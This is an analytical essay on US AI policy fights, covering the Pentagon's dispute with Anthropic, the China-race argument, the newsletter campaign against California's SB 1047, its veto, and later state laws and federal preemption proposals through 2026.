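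The Anthropic dispute comes close to the feared scenario, since it concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Ball, officials said they had no immediate plans for either and objected to a private company setting limits on the military. He partly agreed, writing that companies probably shouldn't put policy limits into defense contracts. He thought the department should have canceled the contract. Instead, Hegseth threatened to stop military contractors from having "any commercial relations" with Anthropic, which Ball called attempted "corporate murder." The official designation was narrower than that threat, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, on thezvi.

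So the case shows that the government is willing to punish a company for refusing its terms, but not that it is taking control of AI. The punishment also did less damage than Ball predicted. He expected it to make capital more expensive for the whole industry, but in November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Still, investors might have paid even more without the dispute, and Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business.

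People who fear AI were just as alarmed by the government's behavior as optimists were. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Alexander said that Congress should probably repeal the supply-chain law because officials had shown they couldn't use it responsibly.

Ball also warns against equating democratic control with government control. That's fair, but a company's control isn't democratic either. If Anthropic had won, its executives, whom voters can't remove, would have kept the power to decide how the military could use Claude.

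His doubts about military AI make central control seem less urgent. He told 80,000 Hours that connecting American military systems through common software could take 15 to 20 years or more, and that some nuclear submarines will stay in service into the 2050s. If it takes decades before AI can run the armed forces, a coup by AI is also decades away, and Congress has time to limit how the military uses it.

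### The China argument

The optimists' other main reason for not slowing down is that China wouldn't. Cowen, who hoped that AI would prolong America's lead, argued in 2023 that waiting would mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no hope of an international agreement, since governments couldn't revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

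The Fable 5 shutdown gives this argument some support. Critics said it gave Chinese open-source developers more time, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could reproduce the reported results. Blocking an American model was pointless if a Chinese one could do the same thing. Reproducing those results took only a routine ability, however, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Restricting abilities that China doesn't have yet would at least work for a while.

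The effect of a delay for testing depends on the size of America's lead. A three-month delay would use up a quarter of a one-year lead, but it would put China in front if American companies were only two months ahead. Cowen's argument is much stronger in the second case, but he doesn't say how large a lead he has in mind. He also doesn't explain why America should never give up some of its lead for safety, which is one of the most valuable uses of a lead.

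The China argument also conflicts with Ball's fear of concentrated power, because a president who thinks AI will decide which country leads the world has a good reason to take charge of the companies that build it. The appeals court deferred to the government on ambiguous parts of the law because national security was involved, and talk of a race with China makes nearly everything about AI a matter of national security. Yet Ball points out that when the Department of War threatened Anthropic, the government had not designated DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company he says is linked to China's military. He thought foreign customers would become warier of American AI as a result, which would not help the United States stay ahead.

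Cowen was too pessimistic about diplomacy, though perhaps only slightly. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI. The announcement doesn't show that China is willing to slow down, and a slowdown would be far harder to agree on than talks because each government would have to check what the other was training. Ball considers a global pause effectively impossible. But he told 80,000 Hours that Trump was more willing than Biden to make a deal with China, and that the most promising subject for international cooperation was keeping humans in charge of automated weapons. The Department of War refused to accept a similar limit from Anthropic, although it might object less to one negotiated between governments.

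## The newsletter campaign against California's SB 1047

Ball's view that lawmakers should wait for clear evidence had its first big test in California in 2024. In February, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Ball and Chau attacked it in their newsletters, and Cowen gave Ball space on his blog to do the same. Wiener amended the bill so heavily that some criticisms that were true in February were false by August. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

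### What the bill required

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer also had to allow for changes others might later make to the model.

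A hazardous capability meant one of these, or something equally severe:

- helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- enabling cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure
- doing at least $500 million of damage by acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person

The capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model.

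A developer who could rule all this out had to certify it under penalty of perjury. Other developers could still train their models, but only with strong security, a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and only if no unreasonable risk of these harms remained.

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the certification and relied on "reasonable care", the usual legal standard for negligence. Developers still had to write a safety plan and be able to shut their models down. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm.

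| | Introduced in February | Passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million, or a covered model given at least 3 × 10^25 operations of further training costing more than $10 million |
| Main duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities or accept safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms |
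| Shutdown | All copies held by "a person" | Copies the developer controls |
| Outside scrutiny | Reports to a state agency | Published safety plans and, from 2026, yearly independent audits |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, paid for by fees on developers | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Criminal penalty | Perjury for a false certification | None |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of development cost, then 30 percent | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

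Under the final version, a company that spent $100 million on computing could owe up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also sue for damages, which had no such limit.

Both versions required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and large data centers to check who their customers were. They also protected whistleblowers and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

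### The campaign

Ball wrote about the bill the night its text came out. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional, he said it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", possibly nationwide. He also said that it would apply to startups as well as large companies, and that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would commit a felony.

To show how hard it would be to rule out misuse, he played a hacker with poor English who pretends to run the computers at a wastewater plant. GPT-4 wrote him a polished email telling employees to reset their passwords. A real hacker could have added a malicious link.

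In April, Cowen posted an email from Ball on his much better-known blog, Marginal Revolution, adding only a link to Ball's newsletter. In the post, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, Ball says developers would have to "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability. He asks whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had faced jail over crimes committed with their computers.

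These posts did little to stop the bill at first. The state Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Chau, who also ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, then wrote on From the New World that the bill would entrench large companies and "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used."

In August, the tech news site Pirate Wires published Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which blamed the bill on effective altruists, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. Ball said that one group they funded, the Center for AI Safety, had drafted the bill "in all but name," and that the movement had worked with Wiener on housing for years.

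Alexander, who supported the bill, agrees that safety advocates shaped it. In *SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story*, on Astral Codex Ten, he says that an ex-girlfriend of his had explained AI risk to Wiener, and that many of the bill's details came from the Center for AI Safety and two other sponsors. These origins reveal little about what the bill would do. Ball also claimed, wrongly, that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed the bill. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had already counted "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" among the bill's supporters.

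That same month, Wiener accepted many amendments proposed by Anthropic. Ball had thought the company's requests sensible and hoped for a compromise, but the result disappointed him. In a Hyperdimensional post, he conceded that if AI became dangerous enough, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" to deal with it. He didn't think it was that dangerous yet, and he wanted policy to "react to known facts." In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Chau admitted that the bill had improved but compared the amended version to dropping two nuclear bombs on Silicon Valley instead of three.

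### Did developers have to guarantee safety?

The word "guarantee" exaggerated the bill's requirements from the start. The February version required developers to determine whether they could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, and it allowed the others to go ahead with safeguards. An April amendment, shown in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made the certification an optional "limited duty exemption".

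Even so, Ball was right that the standard was demanding. A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and general-purpose models sometimes have abilities nobody predicted. Many developers of frontier models probably couldn't have certified them in advance and would have had to accept the safeguards.

Ball's wastewater plant example was much weaker. A plain email about passwords is easy to write without a frontier model, so the example would hardly have met the bill's requirement that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without one. Ball quoted that requirement in February but didn't apply it to his example. In April he also described the bill as covering AI that caused "tens of millions" in damage, when the figure was $500 million. The final text ruled out his example more clearly, because it excluded harms from information an ordinary person could reasonably find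 elsewhere.

Chau gave a similar example, in which an AI's developer becomes liable when someone combines the AI's harmless introductory email with malware. The bill did count a model combined with other software as a derivative model. But the email would again have contributed very little to the crime, and the final text excluded harms to which the model did not materially contribute.

After August, the better objection was that nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant for a frontier model. Ball feared that courts would in effect impose strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it has been. But a developer who took reasonable care would not have broken the bill's rules. Judges could consider how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with other companies' plans.

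The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that state law already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Even without SB 1047, then, a court would have had to decide after a disaster what care an AI developer owed. The bill added duties that applied before anyone was hurt and allowed the state attorney general to enforce them.

Ball softened on this point after the veto. In August he had complained that safety plans were only one of many things a court could weigh. In October, on a Lawfare podcast, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), he said comparing companies' plans would have helped clarify the standard, and publishing them was a good idea in general.

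### Did founders risk jail?

Developers could have faced jail under the bill, but in far fewer circumstances than the critics claimed. Perjury means swearing to something one knows is false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been a felony. By the time Cowen posted Ball's email, the bill also protected developers who made a mistake in good faith, if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they complied.

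Chau quoted a state Senate committee's estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars jailing people for perjury under the bill. The estimate shows that the committee thought prosecutions were possible, but not that anyone would go to prison for failing to predict how people would use a model. Still, a founder might reasonably have hesitated to sign a certification, because after a disaster a prosecutor could have claimed that an overconfident one was a lie.

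Wiener removed the bill's criminal penalties in August. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) told journalists that no criminal violations were left, and Chau agreed, though he said the fines would still bankrupt any individual or small company. But the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model or $10 million adapting one, which individuals and small companies don't do. Lawsuits for damages threatened a developer's survival more than the fines did.

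The institute also claimed that developers would face no civil penalties unless there was harm or an imminent threat. That was true of the large fines, but a company that punished a whistleblower could owe a smaller penalty without any harm to the public. The attorney general could also ask a court to order changes before anything went wrong.

### Would open models become impossible?

The critics' strongest objection was about open models. Ball wrote in February that the bill would outlaw all new open models. That was an overstatement, because many were far less capable than the models the bill targeted, but he had good reason to worry about open models at the frontier.

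Without a certification, a developer had to guard against people misusing the model or building a dangerous version of it. That's hard for a model that anyone can download and alter. But Ball made the duty sound absolute by quoting its clauses on preventing misuse without the introductory words, which limited the duty to "reasonable safeguards and requirements."

An earlier version of the bill's shutdown rule could have effectively banned open models. It defined a shutdown as stopping every copy of a model on any device that "a person" possessed, without making clear whose devices counted. If it included other people's computers, no developer of an open model could have complied. The final version covered only copies that the developer controlled, as Ball acknowledged on the Lawfare podcast.

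NetChoice, a tech trade association, warned that competitors could use the shutdown rule to stop open-source developers' work. The rule required developers to be able to shut down their own models, but it gave competitors no power to do so.

Supporters answered that open release would remain legal. According to SafeSecureAI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a developer could release any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it had no highly hazardous capabilities. This is a good answer for models that pass, but Ball was mostly thinking about later models. He said on the podcast that he couldn't see how the bill was compatible with open versions of systems three or four years more advanced.

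He may well have been right. If a future model could help someone build a biological weapon, and any user could remove its safeguards, releasing it openly would probably have broken the law, which is what the bill's supporters wanted. By August the two sides mainly disagreed about whether such models would exist soon and whether their benefits would be worth the danger.

The final text left a confusing gap. Developers had to take reasonable care over altered copies of their models, including copies that other people had fine-tuned, or trained further. But the bill covered fine-tuned copies only if the extra training had cost more than $10 million, and removing a model's safeguards would normally cost far less. This was probably a drafting mistake, and it supports Ball's complaint that the bill was unclear.

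### Would startups be caught?

Ball was right in February that the bill could cover startups. It applied to models that performed like the largest ones, however little they cost to train, and he pointed out that open-source developers were quickly matching older frontier models with much smaller ones. A startup could therefore have fallen under the law by building an efficient model.

Wiener added a cost threshold to SB 1047 before the August amendments. It was already in the text by June 19, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview attacking the bill. Later, in the comments on Hyperdimensional, a reader listed this and other changes and suggested that the bill now met all of Ball's concerns. Ball agreed that it had improved "a great deal," but he still objected to its unclear safety standards, its unpredictable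 liability and the new state agency.

Chau had also warned that as computing got cheaper, a fixed limit of 10^26 operations would apply to more companies every year. The cost threshold prevented that. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at first and the price of computing then halved twice, they would cost $25 million, and a developer would have to use more than 4 × 10^26 operations before the law applied.

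But this protection also weakened safety. The law would not cover a model trained for $25 million, even though it could be as dangerous as one that had cost $100 million a few years earlier.

The bill put few or no duties on startups, but it could still have hurt them indirectly, because many build their products on open models released by large companies such as Meta. If Meta had stopped releasing its best models, those startups would have had fewer to choose from. How likely that was depends on which side was right in the dispute about open models.

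Chau's claim that the bill would entrench the largest companies fits poorly with what those companies did. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, as did Anthropic after the amendments. Companies sometimes fight rules that would hurt their rivals more, so their opposition isn't conclusive. But the final bill exempted anyone who spent less than the cost thresholds, which made it less likely to protect large companies from small ones.

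### The agency

Both writers distrusted the agency the bill would create. Ball expected it to hire too few experts and to face the interest-group pressure he fears for any AI regulator. He also thought its fees might become "a kind of implicit tax", although the bill's first version limited them to the reasonable cost of administering the law.

In August Chau said that Wiener had merely renamed the Frontier Model Division as the Board of Frontier Models. That's inaccurate, because the California Assembly's June analysis had proposed putting the division under the board. The amendments removed the division and kept the board. Ball argued more carefully that most of the division's important work would continue, and that the state's safety guidelines would in practice become rules. The guidelines could have become rules, but the amendments made that less likely. The bill's February version required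 developers without a certification to implement all relevant guidance, while the final version only required them to consider it.

Ball also warned that developers might have to show California classified information about weapons tests, perhaps in violation of federal law. The bill's final text did not apply where federal law preempted it or where its duties strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Ball had a stronger underlying point, which was that a board that needed an expert on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was doing work better suited to the federal government. But no federal law did that work, so leaving it to the federal government would have protected nobody unless the government acted.

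### The veto

Both houses passed the final bill by about three to one. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous. He also said that the bill did not account for whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He did not mention guarantees, jail, open models or startups.

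These reasons partly conflicted with the campaign's arguments. The critics had wanted the bill to leave small developers alone, but Newsom complained that it covered too little. He also rejected Ball's advice to wait, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he agreed with the critics that regulation needed better evidence.

Alexander thought Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were a pretext. Supporters had limited the bill to large models because its opponents demanded it, he said, and Newsom clearly had no plan for a stricter one. One of Alexander's sources suggested more charitably that Newsom wanted to regulate companies that apply AI instead of those that build it. Alexander replied that this would be useless against terrorists who adapt a model to make weapons, since they won't follow California's rules.

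Newsom had a point about small models, because an AI system built for biology could be dangerous without being expensive. But that is a reason to pass a second law covering small models, and his veto left the large ones unregulated as well.

Alexander's sources in the movement that backed the bill had another explanation. He first names Ron Conway, a billionaire investor and one of Newsom's biggest donors. When Newsom faced a recall in 2021, Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office and helped organize the tech industry's opposition. Alexander says Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047, and he thinks something similar was probably true of two other wealthy opponents, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan.

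This account is plausible but thinly supported. The sources are anonymous and had just lost the fight over the bill. Alexander's evidence doesn't show what Conway said to Newsom or whether it changed Newsom's mind, and Alexander admits that he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared so much. Even if Newsom owed Conway a favor for his donations, he may have vetoed the bill for other reasons.

Public opinion can't easily explain the veto. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25. Alexander thought an earlier poll by opponents used biased wording.

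He also looked at stock prices to see whether the bill would have hurt the industry. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose an average of about half a percent after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. The day before the veto, prediction markets had put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33 percent. If the bill would have cut these companies' value by 30 percent, the veto should have raised their shares by about 11 percent. But if it would have cut their value by 3 percent, the rise would have been only about 1 percent, which ordinary daily price movements could hide.

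So investors didn't expect the bill to devastate big AI companies. The prices are weaker evidence about its effect on open-source developers and startups, the critics' main concern. Alexander answers that Nvidia sells chips to startups too, but startups are only some of its customers.

### How much the newsletters mattered

The newsletters took up the bill early. Ball published his first criticism in February, and he said on the podcast that much of the debate took place on Twitter and Substack before conventional media covered it. His arguments also reached lobbyists. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a case against the bill from the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, cites an article Ball wrote for The Orange County Register. Chau referred his readers to Ball for a full list of the August amendments.

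The newsletters may have influenced the bill's text more than the vote. Ball attacked the performance test and the perjury penalty in February, and both were gone by the end of August. The reader who listed the changes suggested that Ball's efforts might have helped. But startups, investors and academics made similar complaints, and Ball called Anthropic's letter a pivotal moment. He said that Wiener's side had been unwilling to change the core of the bill until the end, and that critics had felt they were repeating themselves. The cost threshold appeared before the changes Anthropic won in August, so the company's letter can't have caused every improvement, but nobody has shown that a newsletter caused any of them.

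Opposition in the state Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, when senators approved the final version. Between those votes, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator sent open letters that Chau says hundreds of startups signed. Several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, also publicly opposed the bill. Because all of this happened at once, it's impossible to tell how many of the extra votes, if any, were due to the newsletters.

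Lofgren's objections, as Chau quotes them, closely resemble Ball's. She said that the bill had little evidence behind it, would harm open-source development, and dealt with dangers that were the federal government's responsibility. The resemblance doesn't show that she got her objections from Ball, and an account that Alexander quotes describes a different influence on Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote an article in Fortune against the bill, and both the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement cited it prominently. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he named Li first among his new advisers on AI.

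Both Li and Conway were named by the bill's supporters, who had reason after losing to play up money and connections. Still, Ball appears in Alexander's history only after the veto, as someone offering a compromise, and Cowen and Chau don't appear at all. Supporters had newsletters too. The Future of Life Institute recommended Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* to journalists, but Mowshowitz didn't persuade the governor to sign the bill, just as Ball hadn't persuaded the legislature to reject it.

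The evidence best supports the view that the newsletters supplied arguments that better-connected opponents could use. No one knows whether Newsom would have signed the bill without the newsletters. His veto message doesn't use their main claims, but his public reasons may not have been his real ones.

After the veto, Ball proposed splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency rules. He also urged safety advocates not to ally with unions and other groups that simply disliked AI. Alexander doubted that opponents would accept even a weaker bill, since the industry had ignored the many concessions supporters had already made. He wanted Ball to show that some opponents would change sides. California tested the idea the following year with SB 53, a narrower bill focused on transparency.

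## State bills and federal preemption in 2025

SB 53 was one of more than a thousand AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Opponents could no longer concentrate on a single bill, as they had with SB 1047. Their main argument became that a "patchwork" of state laws, each perhaps tolerable alone, would together regulate AI for the whole country without a vote in Congress.

Ball had argued in 2024 that some of these questions belonged to Congress. That July, he appeared on a Lawfare podcast, *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), with Rozenshtein, a law professor and his co-author on an article about the subject. Rozenshtein said a state could reasonably decide how people use AI within its borders. But he said rules about how companies build models affect everyone, and an AI-made bioweapon would threaten California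 no more than any other state. He accepted that leaving such rules to Congress might mean having no safety law at all. He also admitted that the line between the two kinds of rules is blurry, because California's limits on car emissions affect the whole car industry.

Ball's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) describes three ways a patchwork of state laws can develop. The laws can become nearly identical. They can also settle into a few types, in which case the strictest usually becomes the national standard, as happened with data privacy. Or they can differ too much to sort into types. In January 2026, Ball thought AI laws were probably heading for this last outcome.

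The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws overlap. Suppose one state's reporting rule costs a company $200,000 a year. If twenty states pass similar rules, and a report written for the strictest state satisfies the others, the company still pays about $200,000. If every state requires a different report, it pays $4 million. OpenAI could afford either amount, but a startup might not be able to.

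### How many bills there were

In *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, examined the famous number. He took the first three figures below from a November 2025 count by the tracking service MultiState.

| State AI bills in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Introduced | 1,136 |
| Enacted | 136 |
| Enacted and directly regulating AI companies | 26 |
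| Enacted and specifically about frontier models | 1 |

The last row is SB 53. New York's RAISE Act became law in December, after the count. A tech industry group reached nearly the same totals, 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted, so the two sides roughly agree on the numbers. Ball didn't rely on the total, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited him as saying that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. Many of the rest set up study committees or dealt with AI-generated child pornography. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, was still citing "1,200" bills in March 2026 as proof that the states were each taking a different approach.

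These figures show that the headline number was misleading, but they don't show how heavy the burden was. SB 1047 was only one bill, but its opponents had good reason to think it could affect the whole industry.

Ball thought the number had become more meaningful by 2026, when there were too many serious bills for him to cover alone. A Tennessee bill would have made it a felony to train a model that could act as a companion. A Florida bill required chatbots to remind users every hour that they weren't talking to a human. But both were proposals, and only about one in eight AI bills introduced in 2025 became law.

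### Texas and discrimination

Ball began 2025 by attacking HB 1709, a bill introduced by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas. The bill was mainly meant to stop AI from discriminating against people in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. In Hyperdimensional, Ball called it by far the most aggressive AI regulation in America with a serious chance of becoming law.

HB 1709 lacked the limits of SB 1047, which had covered only very expensive models and very large harms. It would have required developers, cloud companies, and medium and large businesses that used AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." They would also have had to write risk reports, and keep them updated, for any system that could play a major part in an important decision. Most fines would have ranged from $50,000 to $100,000 per violation. A new state council could have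 issued binding rules on the ethical use of AI, and Ball thought this power would make the council the most powerful AI regulator in the country.

Ball's main objection concerned disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can count as discrimination if it hurts one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. He argued that the bill made no sense without this doctrine, because there would be little point in forcing companies to write reports saying they weren't discriminating on purpose. He seems right about how the bill worked, but someone who thinks unintended discrimination does real damage would see the bill's reliance on the doctrine as a reason to support it.

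Ball's hiring example was less convincing. He listed seven ways an employer might use AI, from writing a job description to setting a salary, and said each would need its own impact assessment. But the bill's definition covered a system only if its output was likely to change the decision and weighed more heavily than any other factor. Software that filters applicants could meet that test, but a chatbot that drafts the job description or schedules the interview almost certainly wouldn't. Ball quoted the definition and praised it for narrowing the bill, but largely ignored it in his examples.

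Fortune (2025) quoted his complaint that companies would have to rewrite their reports constantly because frontier models change almost monthly. Texas eventually passed a much lighter bill by Capriglione, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 22. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* describes bans on intentional misuse, including intentional discrimination, and a 36-month "sandbox" that gives developers some legal protection. Under the new law, a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent.

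Texas adopted most of what Ball wanted on discrimination, though there is no evidence that legislators got the idea from him. He had noted that the first bill clashed with the priorities of the Republican Party, which had just won an election partly on deregulation.

According to Ball, bills like the first Texas one failed in every state in 2025. Colorado had passed one in 2024, but postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices to consumers. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both went to court against Colorado. The strictest law did not become the national standard in this case, but it might have if nobody had fought it.

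### SB 53 and SB 1047 compared

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a working group that included Fei-Fei Li for advice. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group ironically recommended mostly the kinds of policies he had just vetoed, though it avoided serious discussion of legal liability. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the recommendations, and Newsom signed it in late September 2025. The California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor."

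The table compares SB 53 with the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed. The details of SB 53 come mostly from Brookings and a late California Legislature analysis.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and review it every year |
| Before release | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a report on the model, including the results of risk assessments |
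| Liability for a catastrophe | State could sue for damages | No new liability |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No such rule |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
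| State body | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing emergency services office |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, with confidential channels inside the company |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

The most important change, shown in the first three rows, is that SB 53 mainly makes companies tell the public how careful they are, while SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether they had been careful enough. The fines are also much smaller. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum for a first violation falls from $10 million to $1 million.

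Ball supported the new bill, SB 53, partly because, as Wiblin reports, "reasoning models" had impressed him. The bill also fit his distrust of detailed government rules. He thought officials would probably do more harm than good by telling developers how to reduce risks, whereas disclosure would add little burden because most frontier developers already wrote the kind of documents it required.

But a law that requires only what companies already do won't change much. Such a law matters most for a careless company, which can comply by publishing very little. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of xAI. He says it complies by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices "in cursory and general terms," and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. He still thinks the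 state was right to start with a light law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and later amended it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). Bullock considers the law's transparency rules substantially identical to California's, although New York's Department of Financial Services can add some rules.

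The Trump administration cited RAISE, alongside Colorado's discrimination law, as an example of a "woke" law from a Democratic state, which is a strange description of a law about catastrophic risk. In his January 2026 survey, published four weeks after RAISE was enacted, Ball criticized five other New York bills but didn't mention RAISE. The survey covered bills still under consideration, so the omission doesn't mean he approved of it. Still, it would be hard for him to call RAISE's main duties intolerable when he had supported nearly the same ones in California. He could more easily object to a second state imposing them.

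The two laws give different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can meet both by reporting everything within 72 hours and imminent threats within 24 hours. Illinois has since passed a third frontier AI law, which also requires audits. These laws look much more like a few similar rules, one of them the strictest, than like a patchwork. Even so, Illinois legislators have in effect decided that companies in San Francisco need auditors, and Ball and Rozenshtein thought one state shouldn't make that kind of decision for the others.

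### From a ten-year ban to a federal minimum

Congress had considered blocking nearly all of this in the summer of 2025. Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House version banned such regulation directly, while the Senate Commerce Committee's version attached a condition to federal money, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). PolitiFact reported that states that refused to stop regulating AI would have lost their share of a $42 billion broadband program. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

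Its supporters kept trying, but later proposals offered more in return.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, summer 2025 | Ten-year ban | None |
| Ball's draft, autumn 2025 | Three-year ban on four kinds of law aimed at AI developers | Disclosure |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws "specifically regulating" AI development | Disclosure, incident reports, audits |
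| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties in those three areas | Disclosure, incident reports, audits |
| Planned rewrite, November 2026 | Only weaker state laws give way | Same, with additions |

Republicans also tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill in November 2025, and failed again. The executive order followed on December 11 and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State legislators weren't much discouraged, and introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Ball wished the administration luck but said a president can do only so much about state laws without Congress.

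### What should replace the state laws?

Supporters of preemption disagreed about whether Congress should replace the state laws it removed. Bullock says the moratorium would have replaced them with "essentially nothing." Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring the moratorium back, and in September 2025 he proposed letting the government suspend federal rules that AI companies found inhibiting, according to the Center for American Progress (2025).

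Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave Congress a list of precedents in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. They support both sides of this disagreement. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access and did not create a federal tax to replace theirs. But in aviation and drug safety, two of his other examples, federal agencies set rules.

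Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Ball published a draft federal law, which he explained in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. Companies with widely used chatbots would also have to publish a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. These disclosure duties would be permanent. In return, for three years states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws on consumer protection, privacy, civil rights and negligence would still apply to AI.

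He conceded Bullock's point that preemption works best when people broadly agree on the right rules, and admitted that there is no such agreement about AI. He still preferred a pause in state lawmaking to what he called "a spin of the roulette wheel."

Three months later Ball wrote that his proposal would have blocked "almost literally every law" in his survey of state bills. But in the autumn he had said that the ban would cover only laws that applied to AI developers, and that states could still stop schools from using AI in certain ways. The survey included a Washington bill restricting how schools use AI, a Missouri bill about data centers, and another that would require anyone who shares an AI-made image to label it. Either he was exaggerating or he now wanted a wider ban than the one he had first described.

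The White House was less interested in an exchange, at least early in 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, much as SB 53 does. The bill also required plans to protect children who use chatbots. In February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. Ball wanted Congress to impose some of the same duties, but the White House hadn't yet proposed a federal law to replace the state ones when it wrote its letter.

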